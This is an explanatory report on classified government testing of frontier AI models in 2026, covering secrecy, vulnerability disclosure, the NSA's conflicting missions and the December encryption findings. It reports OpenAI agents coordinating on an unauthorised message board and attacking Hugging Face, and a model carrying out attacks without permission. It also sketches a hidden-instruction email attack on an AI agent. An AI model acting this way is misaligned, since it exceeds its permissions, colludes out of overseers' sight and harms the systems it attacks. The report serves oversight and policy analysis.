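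Governments can exclude foreigners from unclassified work too. A US directive in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). If the government put the same condition on a model under review, a civilian institute would have to exclude its foreign staff from even unclassified tests of that model.

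Secure rooms also make the work slower. People handle compartmented intelligence in protected rooms, where they can't bring their phones and usually can't reach the open internet. Machine-learning engineers are used to downloading a new tool and using it the same day, but with a classified network, someone has to approve the tool and transfer it onto the network first.

Computing power is also harder to get on a classified network. When evaluators test a model through an AI company's service, the company handles the hardware, and ten attempts at AISI's simulated corporate network cost around $850 for some models. On a classified network, the agency needs enough suitable chips in place before the model arrives. Amazon's top secret cloud helps, but there is no public figure for how much of it evaluators can use.

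Cleared specialists may also lose touch with their field. Methods for drawing out a model's abilities change within months, and researchers pass them on through public code, conferences and conversations with friends at other laboratories. Specialists who spend the week in a room without internet access have to catch up in the evenings, and they can't describe a problem from work to the people most likely to know the answer. The concern is reasonable, though the effect would be difficult to measure from outside.

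Mixed teams reduce some of these problems. AISI's chemistry and biology team puts machine-learning researchers and software engineers alongside virologists, behavioural scientists and biosecurity experts. Experience at Dstl or in national security helps an applicant but isn't required. In the United States, CAISI can bring in evaluators from other agencies through TRAINS. In both countries, uncleared engineers could build and debug the tests with harmless questions, and cleared colleagues could then run them with classified questions. The engineers would still not see how their software behaved in the real test.

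The government can also clear some of a developer's own engineers. It already does this for selected staff at companies with classified contracts, but the company itself needs approval first, including a check on foreign ownership and influence. DCSA aims to finish that vetting within 14 days in 90% of cases. The engineers then wait much longer for their own clearances, and foreign colleagues can't apply. Cleared company staff could solve technical problems during a test, though they would also be helping to examine their employer's product.

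In December 2026, the NSA was also considering requiring clearances for company staff who use AI to study cryptography, and asking to see their findings first, according to a Reuters report relayed in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work. If the NSA imposes the requirement and clearance times for industry applicants don't improve, a researcher who applies for a Top Secret clearance will wait about eight months before resuming the work.

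## What does secrecy cost, and what does it protect?

When a government tests a model in secret, the public has to take the government's word about the result instead of the company's. Officials can have good reasons for secrecy. Test questions lose value once they leak, details of a weakness can help criminals, and companies may share more information if they trust the government to keep it private. But these reasons justify much less secrecy than the American government practised in 2026.

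### What needs to stay secret?

Companies train language models on text from the internet, so a published test question may end up in a model's training data. Suppose a hacking test has 100 tasks and a model can solve 40% of them without having seen the solutions. If 20 tasks have leaked and the model has memorised their solutions, it will solve those 20 plus 40% of the other 80, and score 52%. On a test for a dangerous ability, this error makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer who has seen the questions could also cause the opposite error by training the model to fail them. Evaluators therefore need to keep the questions private. The NSA has another reason for secrecy, because publishing a task based on a secret technique would reveal what the agency knows.

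Evaluators don't need to hide how a test works. AISI has published the number of machines and steps in The Last Ones, a test range, along with the limit on each attempt and its estimate of how long a human expert would need. It kept using the range to test new models for months afterward.

Published results could help attackers, but the risk is greater for some results than for others. Developers advertise what their models can do, and criminals can try a released model themselves, so they learn little from a government report that the model is good at hacking. Instructions for getting past a model's safeguards would help them more, and the developer needs time to fix the problem before anyone publishes them. But an evaluator can report that a jailbreak took six hours to develop, as AISI did for GPT-5.5, without explaining how to do it.

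Unreleased models need more protection, because a report on one would show foreign spies what is worth stealing. In December 2026, the NSA said foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' models, research and people (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Publishing results only at launch would avoid most of this problem.

Companies are probably more open with a government that can keep secrets. VandeHei reported that the companies and the administration had been discussing the encryption findings privately since the summer and had kept them secret for months. The companies would probably have been less frank if they had expected a public report.

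AISI's experience is more mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly given it unreleased models knowing that it publishes results, so they evidently accept some publicity. But Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 a few weeks after AISI disclosed what Mythos 5 had done in its tests. There is no public evidence that the disclosure was the reason, but if it was, AISI lost the chance to test a new model because it published.

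Whether to keep the exact threshold for a covered frontier model secret is a harder question. A developer that knew the threshold could adjust a model to score just below it and avoid a review. But the review is voluntary, so a developer can already avoid it by not asking for one. A general description could be enough for the public, for example that the threshold is meant to catch models that can take over a well-defended company network without human help.

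The government could also confirm that it had tested a model. Doing so before the launch might reveal a company's plans, and if officials announced only some of their tests, people would start to draw conclusions when no test was announced. Announcing every test after the model's launch would avoid both problems, but it would leave out any model that the government had persuaded a company not to launch.

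### CAISI stops publishing

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the Journal relied on unnamed sources and named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. A White House spokeswoman responded that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

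The Journal linked the pause to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also described a dispute over responsibilities, in which some officials thought the order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did. Transformer treated the pause as one of several ways the administration had sidelined CAISI. Concern about misuse could justify delaying a report or removing details from it, but it is a poor reason to stop reports on models that anyone can already download.

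Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected later that month in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. The letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) praises the NSA's expertise and supports its involvement. Budd argued that published findings help other researchers and businesses, citing CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. He asked the White House to let CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible", which would have left the NSA free to keep its own tests classified.

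The pause seems to have had at least one exception, because the assessment of Kimi K3 that CAISI wrote with AISI came out that summer. CAISI also kept publishing on methods, including its draft guidance on uplift studies. Kimi K3 is Chinese, like the DeepSeek models, so the administration may have been more willing to publicise results about foreign models than about American ones, though one case isn't enough to be sure.

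By November, the pause no longer looked temporary. ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August. Some critics worried that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the AI industry, now that its staff were reporting informally to the White House. Others thought closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Without published assessments, outsiders are unlikely to find out who is right.

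### A seven-page secret

The administration also withheld the August framework, although an official had acknowledged that it was not classified. The official said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, quoted in Protect Democracy's *Complaint*, 2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. According to The Next Web, the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework.

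On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms on which they took part, and the rules for deciding who got early access to a model. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold. It sued four agencies on 1 September.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog post, summarises the government's letter of 30 October. The agencies had found 30 records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework itself, and withheld every page.

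The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption. That exemption covers only properly classified information, so the claim is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. Officials may have classified all or part of the document later, or the official may have been wrong. The government also cited a law on sharing cybersecurity information and the confidentiality of advice within the executive branch. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

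The refusal did reveal that 28 of the 30 records were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before release. The earliest dates from 25 June, so the government was already approving partners more than a month before it finished the framework. The government withheld the partners' names partly because they came from the companies' confidential customer lists. That is a reasonable ground for withholding the names, but not for withholding the rules for choosing the partners.

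Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen and courts cannot review decisions they don't know about. Companies also need to know what the government expects of them. In June, according to the complaint, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with the directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. The department had never before used that export-control power to restrict access to an AI model.

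Protect Democracy also argues in its complaint that secrecy hinders safety research. After OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Other developers could use these findings to make their own tests safer. But they could not find out whether the government's review had checked for the same failure, so they risked repeating its work or missing a danger it had overlooked. Protect Democracy is arguing its own side of a lawsuit, but its point about safety research doesn't depend on who wins.

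Secrecy may also favour large companies. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the government's preview of it. If officials extend the framework to open-weight models, small developers will join a scheme that their largest competitors had the chance to comment on in draft.

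### Did the administration reject models in private?

The most serious claim about secret testing is VandeHei's report on 6 December that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He cites no source, not even an anonymous one. But he mentions spending the week travelling between Washington and San Francisco, so he may well have heard it from officials or company staff in a position to know.

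The claim might also be less new than it sounds. The administration's public interventions in June affected Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, and a journalist could fairly call three models "several". If VandeHei meant only those, the administration had hidden no rejections. However, he said the NSA's reviews went further than the public knew, which suggests that he meant others. His report is reasonable evidence that the NSA reviews unreleased models and sometimes delays them, but it doesn't establish how many models the administration rejected or that any of them had failed a test.

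Two days later, the NSA told Axios that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". Its statement, as Lotz quotes it, is about working with the companies against foreign spies and doesn't mention rejected models. The NSA could hold back one dangerous model and still believe it was not slowing down technology in general. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA also did not say whether it had asked companies to pause their cryptography research.

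VandeHei compared the NSA's reviews to "a secret regulatory regime" and admitted it was not entirely clear why the administration kept them hidden, but he concluded that "this seems like smart, proactive thinking". The encryption findings best support his view, because the government learned of a danger early and could prepare a warning before the public or China knew where to look.

That secret was about how to do something dangerous. The reason for rejecting a model is different, because other developers could use it to check their own models for the same problem. Secret decisions are also hard to challenge. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of using its regulatory power to make companies compete for favourable treatment. If officials rejected a model for a bad reason, its developer might be the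 only outsider who knew, and after what happened to Anthropic it would hesitate to complain.

### Who checks the NSA?

Even officials acting in good faith can get a test wrong. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists objects to letting the NSA's director both set and apply the threshold, which it calls "a concentration of authority with no outside validation".

Errors are common in this kind of work. When AISI's Zero Energy range gave the models a better starting position than intended, the mistake became public and readers could allow for it. Suppose the NSA made the opposite mistake, and a badly configured server made the last step of a simulated attack impossible. Every model would fail, and the director would conclude that none of them was covered. This would look like good news, so people inside the agency would have little reason to look for a fault. Outside researchers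 who had watched one of those models complete a similar attack might doubt the NSA's result if they knew it, but it would be secret.

A secret threshold also makes it hard to tell whether the director treats companies alike. If one company's model scored just above the threshold, the director could raise the threshold slightly and let the model through. There is no evidence that this has happened, but an outsider could not tell if it did.

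The NSA both sets the standard and carries out the tests. That isn't unusual for an agency, but it is much more worrying when the standard and the results are both secret. ABC News gives the example of another agency that does both, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets national safety standards and crash-tests cars. That agency shares its crash data with the public, so carmakers and independent engineers can challenge a result that looks wrong.

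The best reply to the Federation is that other people who can see classified material may be able to check the NSA's work. The Treasury and CISA help build the benchmark, and the director has to consult several officials about the threshold. Developers can also check it, because they run their own hacking tests and know their models best. If the NSA showed a developer its assessment, the developer might quickly spot a result that made no sense.

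The order allows the government to share assessments with developers, but Senator Budd's office interprets it as leaving the NSA's director to decide when. Under that interpretation, the director would control whether one of the main checks on the director's own work took place. Developers are also likely to be better at catching errors that overstate a model's danger than errors that understate it, because they have much less reason to dispute a finding that their model is safe.

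Congress is in a stronger position to insist on seeing the evidence, because the NSA has to keep the intelligence committees informed and they can examine classified material in closed hearings. They could ask for the threshold, the dates of any changes to it and a list of every model the agency has reviewed. This would be a good way to check whether the NSA had treated companies fairly, but the committees would be less likely to spot a faulty test unless they had staff who understood machine learning or could call on cleared experts who did.

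It's unclear how much of this oversight has taken place. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) described lawmakers attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy in August. Protect Democracy alleged in September that Congress had not seen the rules. The intelligence committees may have received briefings that neither Tucker nor Protect Democracy knew about.

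Congress could also make the problem more pressing. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, describes a bill from Senator Warner that would make NSA review mandatory and back it with penalties. Under the voluntary system, a company that distrusts the NSA's test can in principle decline it. Under Warner's bill, it would have to accept the test or risk a penalty, which would strengthen the case for outside assessors like those the Federation proposes.

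### Does secrecy come from the staff or the organisation?

AISI works closely with part of an intelligence agency and still publishes a good deal. In 2026 it reported how often named models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed its simulated attacks, and disclosed that one of OpenAI's models had carried out attacks without permission. It withholds some information, including the full scope of its methods. Kyle said in 2025 that the government could not discuss the results of its tests publicly, but AISI has been more open than he suggested. Outsiders still can't tell what share of its results it publishes.

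Adam Beaumont, who had come from GCHQ, was AISI's director for much of this period. The institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and its evaluation of Mythos Preview while he was in charge, so having an intelligence official as director didn't prevent it from publishing. CAISI stopped publishing because White House officials told it to. It was still a civilian body in the Commerce Department at the time, and no intelligence agency had taken it over.

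Secrecy therefore depends less on the use of security specialists than on who controls publication and what the organisation normally does with its findings. CAISI normally published its assessments, so officials had to instruct it to stop, and within three weeks a newspaper had reported the instruction and a senator had objected. The NSA normally keeps its findings secret, so a result stays unpublished unless someone decides to release it, and there is no instruction for a journalist to discover.

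An intelligence agency can still publish when it has a duty to advise the public. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, yet it publishes threat assessments that draw on classified intelligence. The NSA also issues security guidance, as it did on encryption in December. If the White House wanted it to, the NSA could publish short summaries of its model tests, leaving out the test questions and any secret techniques.

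Keeping evaluation in a civilian institute makes publication easier but doesn't guarantee it. AISI has been in the Cabinet Office since July 2026, close to the prime minister, and a minister could presumably give it the same instruction the White House gave CAISI.

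## Do the agencies' other missions conflict with evaluation?

An evaluator should report a dangerous model and any software flaws the model finds, but an agency that also collects intelligence may want to use the model and keep the flaws secret. Secret evaluation results are harder to trust when the agency that keeps them can benefit from them.

Suppose the NSA tests a model on a simulated network that includes a commercial router, and the model breaks in through a flaw that nobody knew about. A civilian evaluator would tell the manufacturer, which would fix the flaw. The NSA might know that a foreign ministry uses the same router, and that a fix would stop the agency from using the flaw to get into the ministry's network.

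The NSA has kept such flaws secret before. According to press reports, it used a tool called EternalBlue for more than five years to break into foreign systems through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, reportedly after the NSA warned it about the flaw, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread around the world and disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England.

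The conflict over a model's abilities is less direct. If evaluators find that a model is very good at breaking into networks, they might advise its developer to restrict it or delay its release. NSA evaluators would be giving this advice about a tool that their colleagues want.

This interest wouldn't always make the NSA lenient. Its director sets the threshold for a covered frontier model, and an agency that wants early access to as many models as possible has a reason to set it low. With a low threshold, the government would test more models, which might be good for the public, but developers would have reason to suspect that the NSA was testing some of them mainly to get access to them.

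GCHQ has the same mixture of interests, but less control over evaluation, because AISI runs the British tests and reports the results.

### Who decides whether to disclose a flaw?

The American government makes these decisions through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The White House published the current rules in November 2017, six months after WannaCry.

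An agency must submit a flaw if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The NSA, as secretariat, circulates the submission to the other agencies, which have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it and whether they agree with the proposal to disclose or withhold the flaw. If they can't agree, an Equities Review Board with members from ten departments and agencies votes on it. The ten include the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of, as well as Commerce, Homeland Security, the Treasury and the CIA. The members weigh the flaw's value for intelligence, police or military work against how many people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw and how much damage it could do. If the board withholds a flaw, it must reconsider the decision every year.

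The public can't tell how often the board chooses secrecy. The government has reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it kept secret. In 2015, the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its own review. Even if that figure is right, the flaws it withheld could include the most dangerous ones, and the agency could have used some of the others for years before disclosing them.

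Agreements with companies or foreign partners can also exempt a flaw from the normal review. In 2016, the FBI paid for a way into a locked iPhone and then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

GCHQ published an outline of its own process in November 2018. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, considers each flaw, starting from the assumption that disclosure is in the national interest. If the panel does not agree to disclose the flaw, the case goes to a board whose chair usually comes from the NCSC. The NCSC's chief executive makes the final decision in most disputes, but can refer exceptional cases to GCHQ's director and the Foreign Secretary. GCHQ reviews each decision to withhold at least once a year, and the independent commissioner who oversees its intrusive powers also oversees this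 process. The process excludes some flaws, including those that a foreign partner has already considered and then shared with Britain.

The British disclosure process gives more power to the defensive side, while the American one gives a vote to departments that collect no intelligence. The NCSC's chief executive still answers to the director of GCHQ, so British decisions rarely leave GCHQ, which benefits from secrecy.

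### Do these processes cover AI?

Officials wrote both sets of rules before AI models could find serious flaws by themselves. If an NSA analyst used a model to find a flaw in a popular program, the American process should still apply, because it depends on whether the flaw is new and unknown to the public, not on how the analyst found it. It's less clear whether the process would apply to a flaw found during an early-access test. The executive order requires nondisclosure rules for those tests, and the government might treat those rules as the kind of agreement that exempts a flaw from the normal review.

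The number of flaws is a more practical problem. If ten agencies each spent 15 minutes on each of the 10,000 or more flaws that Mythos found, together they would need at least 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of one person's full-time work. The agencies could disclose nearly everything automatically and discuss only a few cases. But they could also leave thousands of flaws in a queue, which would keep those flaws secret without anyone deciding to.

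A bug in the software that runs a model is an ordinary flaw, but flaws in the model itself fit the rules less well. A jailbreak is harder to classify because the American rules exclude some misuse of a product's normal features, and a jailbreak may be just a cleverly worded request. Intelligence agencies would have good reasons to keep some of these weaknesses secret. For example, if a foreign official had an AI agent that read his email, a hidden instruction in a message could make the agent forward his files. AISI routinely reports such weaknesses to developers, but no public rule clearly requires the NSA or GCHQ to do the same.

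Neither process covers an evaluator's main finding, which is how capable the model is. A model's skill at hacking isn't a flaw in a product, so no board has to vote on whether to disclose it.

AI may also reduce the benefit of keeping flaws secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of secret flaws each year. At that rate, an agency that kept a flaw for three years would run about a 16% risk of someone else finding it. If better models raised the yearly rate to 50%, the three-year risk would be about 88%. An agency that expected its adversaries to have similar models would have much less to gain from keeping flaws secret. However, it might use each flaw quickly, before someone else found it.

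### The NSA as a customer

The NSA was already experimenting with versions of Mythos when Kosiba asked for access to "all the models" in August 2026, according to a New York Times report that DiMolfetta relayed. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the agency was testing the defences of American military networks and seeing how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

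The work on foreign networks could serve both missions. It would show how a model performs against real systems with real defenders, which AISI's simulated networks can't, and it would give the NSA a list of ways into those systems. If an agency found that Mythos was highly effective against Iranian networks, it would have learned something important about the model, but it could hardly publish the finding without warning Iran.

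Intelligence agencies had also tested the model on American systems, working with Anthropic, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, a June Associated Press story carried by KIRO 7. Senator Warner told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and attributed the claim to the head of the NSA. An unnamed official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. The official's version is easier to believe, since finding a weakness is often much quicker than breaking in through it. If either account is right, the NSA had good reasons to want Mythos for defence.

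Meanwhile, the NSA's parent department, the Pentagon, was in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which made Mythos. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance inside the United States and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The company sued, and a federal judge concluded that the Pentagon's action was unconstitutional and temporarily blocked parts of it. The dispute was still unresolved in late August, although the NSA had negotiated exceptions that let it use Mythos.

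Anthropic was therefore supposed to offer its unreleased models to an agency of the department it was suing. One of the disputed terms concerned surveillance, which is close to the NSA's own work. Anthropic might reasonably worry that the Pentagon would use a test result against it in court or in negotiations. It might also be tempted to please the NSA, its closest ally in the department, by giving it more access than a test required. There is no public evidence that the dispute affected any evaluation. But if SAN is right that the administration pushed Collin Burns out of CAISI over his ties to Anthropic, it is odd that the NSA's reliance on Anthropic's model for its own work raised no similar concern.

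### The Dual_EC_DRBG affair

The NSA's role in a public encryption standard is the best-documented case of its missions conflicting. Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Computers produce these numbers with an algorithm that starts from a secret value and keeps updating it. In 2006, NIST approved four such algorithms, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG.

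The algorithm uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which multiplying a point by a number is easy but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. In slightly simplified form, the algorithm calculates sQ, where s is its current secret value, and uses most of the result as the random output. It then calculates sP to get the next secret value.

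Whoever chose the two points could have picked a secret number d and made P equal to dQ. They could then multiply the output sQ by d to get the next secret value, since d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, and predict everything the algorithm produced afterwards. The algorithm leaves 16 bits out of each output, so they would have to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. They could not show that anyone knew d, and NIST left the algorithm in the standard. In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had deliberately engineered the weakness, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the algorithm the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening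 the product.

NIST advised people to stop using the algorithm and later removed it from the standard. Outside experts who reviewed the affair recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. The NSA never publicly admitted planting a weakness, but its former research director, Michael Wertheimer, wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop support for the algorithm had been "regrettable".

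The weakness also endangered American companies. Juniper, which makes network equipment, had used the algorithm with its own choice of Q. In 2015, it disclosed that someone had tampered with its software, and researchers found that the intruder had replaced Q with another value. The intruder could probably decrypt traffic that Juniper's customers believed was private.

NIST's reliance on the NSA damaged its reputation, because people who had trusted its standards began to wonder whether they contained other hidden weaknesses. CAISI is part of NIST, so it has the same reputation to protect when it works with the NSA on model testing. NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, which allowed outsiders to spot the possible backdoor within about a year. The hacking benchmark is classified, so only people the government chooses to show it to could find a similar problem. But a biased benchmark would be worth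 much less to the NSA than a way to read encrypted messages, so the agency would have less reason to create one.

An earlier case is more favourable to the NSA. In the 1970s, it helped IBM with the Data Encryption Standard, and outsiders suspected that changes to the design hid a weakness. Well over a decade later, around 1990, academics discovered a method of attack and found that the changes had made the design unusually good at resisting it. IBM and the NSA had already known about the method and kept it secret. But the NSA had also favoured a short key, which made the standard easier to break by trying every possible key.

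### The encryption findings of December 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed. The companies reported them promptly to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

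VandeHei reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. A mathematical weakness can be very important before anyone can exploit it in practice. Suppose that breaking a key normally takes 2^128 steps, and a new method reduces this to 2^100. A cryptographer might call the system "broken" because the new method is about 268 million times faster, but a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. These numbers are invented, because neither the companies nor the government has published the real ones.

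The public learned about the findings in a confusing order. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new "post-quantum" standards that NIST designed to withstand future quantum computers. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Two days after Anthropic's publication, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those same standards, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use.

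*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the warning to Anthropic's lattice research. The mistake was understandable, since the NSA had not said which discoveries it meant, but an administrator who therefore thought the new standards were the weak ones might well have delayed the switch that the NSA wanted.

The warnings also differed in tone. The NSA's release described a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both could be true, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later. That is a much more serious problem for military plans that must stay secret until 2045 than for a card payment.

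Along with its warning, the NSA published guidance telling operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government had not approved for those networks, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Some of these methods are widely used on websites and in cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not say in the guidance that anyone had broken them, but outsiders soon began to speculate. The next day, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had confirmed that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice paper.

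Whitehouse was clearer than the Americans but could disclose little more. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he said questions about who made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA". He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should move their most important systems by the end of 2030. Its advice that week called for "urgent action" in line with it.

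The NSA was probably the best-qualified body in the world to judge the findings. It has claimed to be the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, and it knows which systems the government relies on. It may also know whether China or Russia has found the same weaknesses.

The same skills gave the NSA an interest in the answer. If foreign governments used the affected encryption, the agency might be able to read messages it had already recorded, and it could read more for every month they delayed switching. The NSA warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, and it had probably done the same. The networks it protects were also less exposed than the public's, at least officially, because the methods on its list were not approved for them. The agency would therefore suffer less than the public if a weakness in those methods stayed secret.

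The administration's reported request that the companies pause their work fits either motive. A pause would make it harder for China to steal an attack while the vulnerable encryption was still in use. It would also keep private companies from discovering and publishing methods that the NSA might want for itself. In their joint statement, the companies defended their testing by saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They didn't mention a request to pause, but they seem to be arguing against one.

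In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and cybersecurity researcher Soghoian (2026) asked whether the NSA had known about the weaknesses all along. He pointed out that only people with access to classified information could say, because the agency's codebreaking successes are among its best-kept secrets. He argued that if the NSA had known and kept quiet, it had deprived the country of time to replace its encryption in an orderly way. He also thought that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process favoured secrecy and probably did not apply to attacks on the mathematics of encryption. If he is right, the NSA could have decided by itself whether to disclose the weaknesses.

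There is no evidence that the NSA knew about the attack. Whitehouse called the discovery "new", which is slight evidence that it didn't, but the NCSC had heard about the discovery from the Americans, and the NSA might not have told even a close ally about an attack it was using.

In December, the NSA mostly acted as one would hope a defensive agency would. VandeHei reported that it issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, and that they welcomed this. The NSA could lose intelligence if foreign governments followed the advice. However, at least two companies had found weaknesses independently, and other laboratories might soon do the same, so the NSA could not have expected to keep the secret for long. Its behaviour is good evidence of how it acts when a discovery is likely to spread, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if its own staff found a weakness while testing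 a model and nobody else knew.

The companies had published other cryptographic research without this level of secrecy. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them helped researchers without endangering anyone. The December findings did affect systems in use, which is a good reason to withhold the methods regardless of the NSA's interests.

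It was a weaker reason for refusing to name the algorithms. Administrators needed to know which systems to replace first, and the refusal may have protected little. According to Soghoian's account, by 4 December one expert had inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves, and another had heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was broken. If they were right, attackers could have guessed the same, while less expert defenders still had no official answer.

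### Can the agencies be trusted to put defence first?

Defence is also part of the agencies' job, and they sometimes give up an advantage for it. In January 2020, the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, and let the company credit it publicly. The NSA could have used that flaw to disguise malicious software as a trusted program. Disclosing it is better evidence of the agency's commitment to defence than issuing a warning it has no reason to keep secret. The NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a useful warning of that kind in September 2026, when they said that Chinese companies were copying American frontier models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

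The difficulty is that the same leaders decide how much weight to give each mission. In 2013, a group of experts appointed by President Obama after Snowden's leaks recommended moving the NSA's defensive work into a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive staff in 2016, then created a separate Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019. The AI Security Center is part of that directorate, which gives the evaluators some distance from the people who break into foreign networks, but the NSA's director is still in charge of both groups.

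Executive Order 14409 offers some protection by requiring limits on how the government uses a model that a developer submits. Good rules could prevent the NSA from using an unreleased model against foreign networks during the 30-day test. Outsiders can't judge the rules, because the government has withheld the framework. The NSA may also be able to buy access to the same model a few weeks later, as it has with earlier models, so the restriction might only delay that use.

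Limits on the model also might not cover what testers learn from it. In the router example, the agency could return the model and delete its copy, but its staff would still know about the flaw. A more effective rule would require evaluators to tell the manufacturer about any flaw they find during a test, with no exception for intelligence use. Developers would then know that submitting a model could not add to the NSA's private collection of undisclosed flaws. The agency would lose an occasional way into a foreign network, but it would have a stronger claim to be acting as an evaluator.

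Governments could avoid much of the conflict by relying on agencies that don't collect signals intelligence, such as CISA and Dstl. CISA's job is to get flaws fixed, so it would have told the router's manufacturer. Dstl has little to gain from a secret flaw in a commercial product, but it works mainly for the armed forces, which may want to use the models it tests.

Neither could have replaced the NSA in December, because neither specialises in breaking codes. NIST was a more plausible second opinion, since it employs cryptographers and is responsible for the civilian standards. According to Soghoian, NIST made only one statement that week, in which it expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the old ones, but did not appear to address the companies' private findings. The companies had at least told CAISI too, so the NSA was not the only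 part of government that knew.

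## Do the agencies have enough machine-learning skill and staff?

Even an agency with no conflict of interest can run a bad test if its staff don't understand the model. Two published judgements differ on which part of the American government has the right staff. VandeHei claimed in December 2026 that only the NSA could red-team the top models, but Transformer had reported that July that CAISI was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment.

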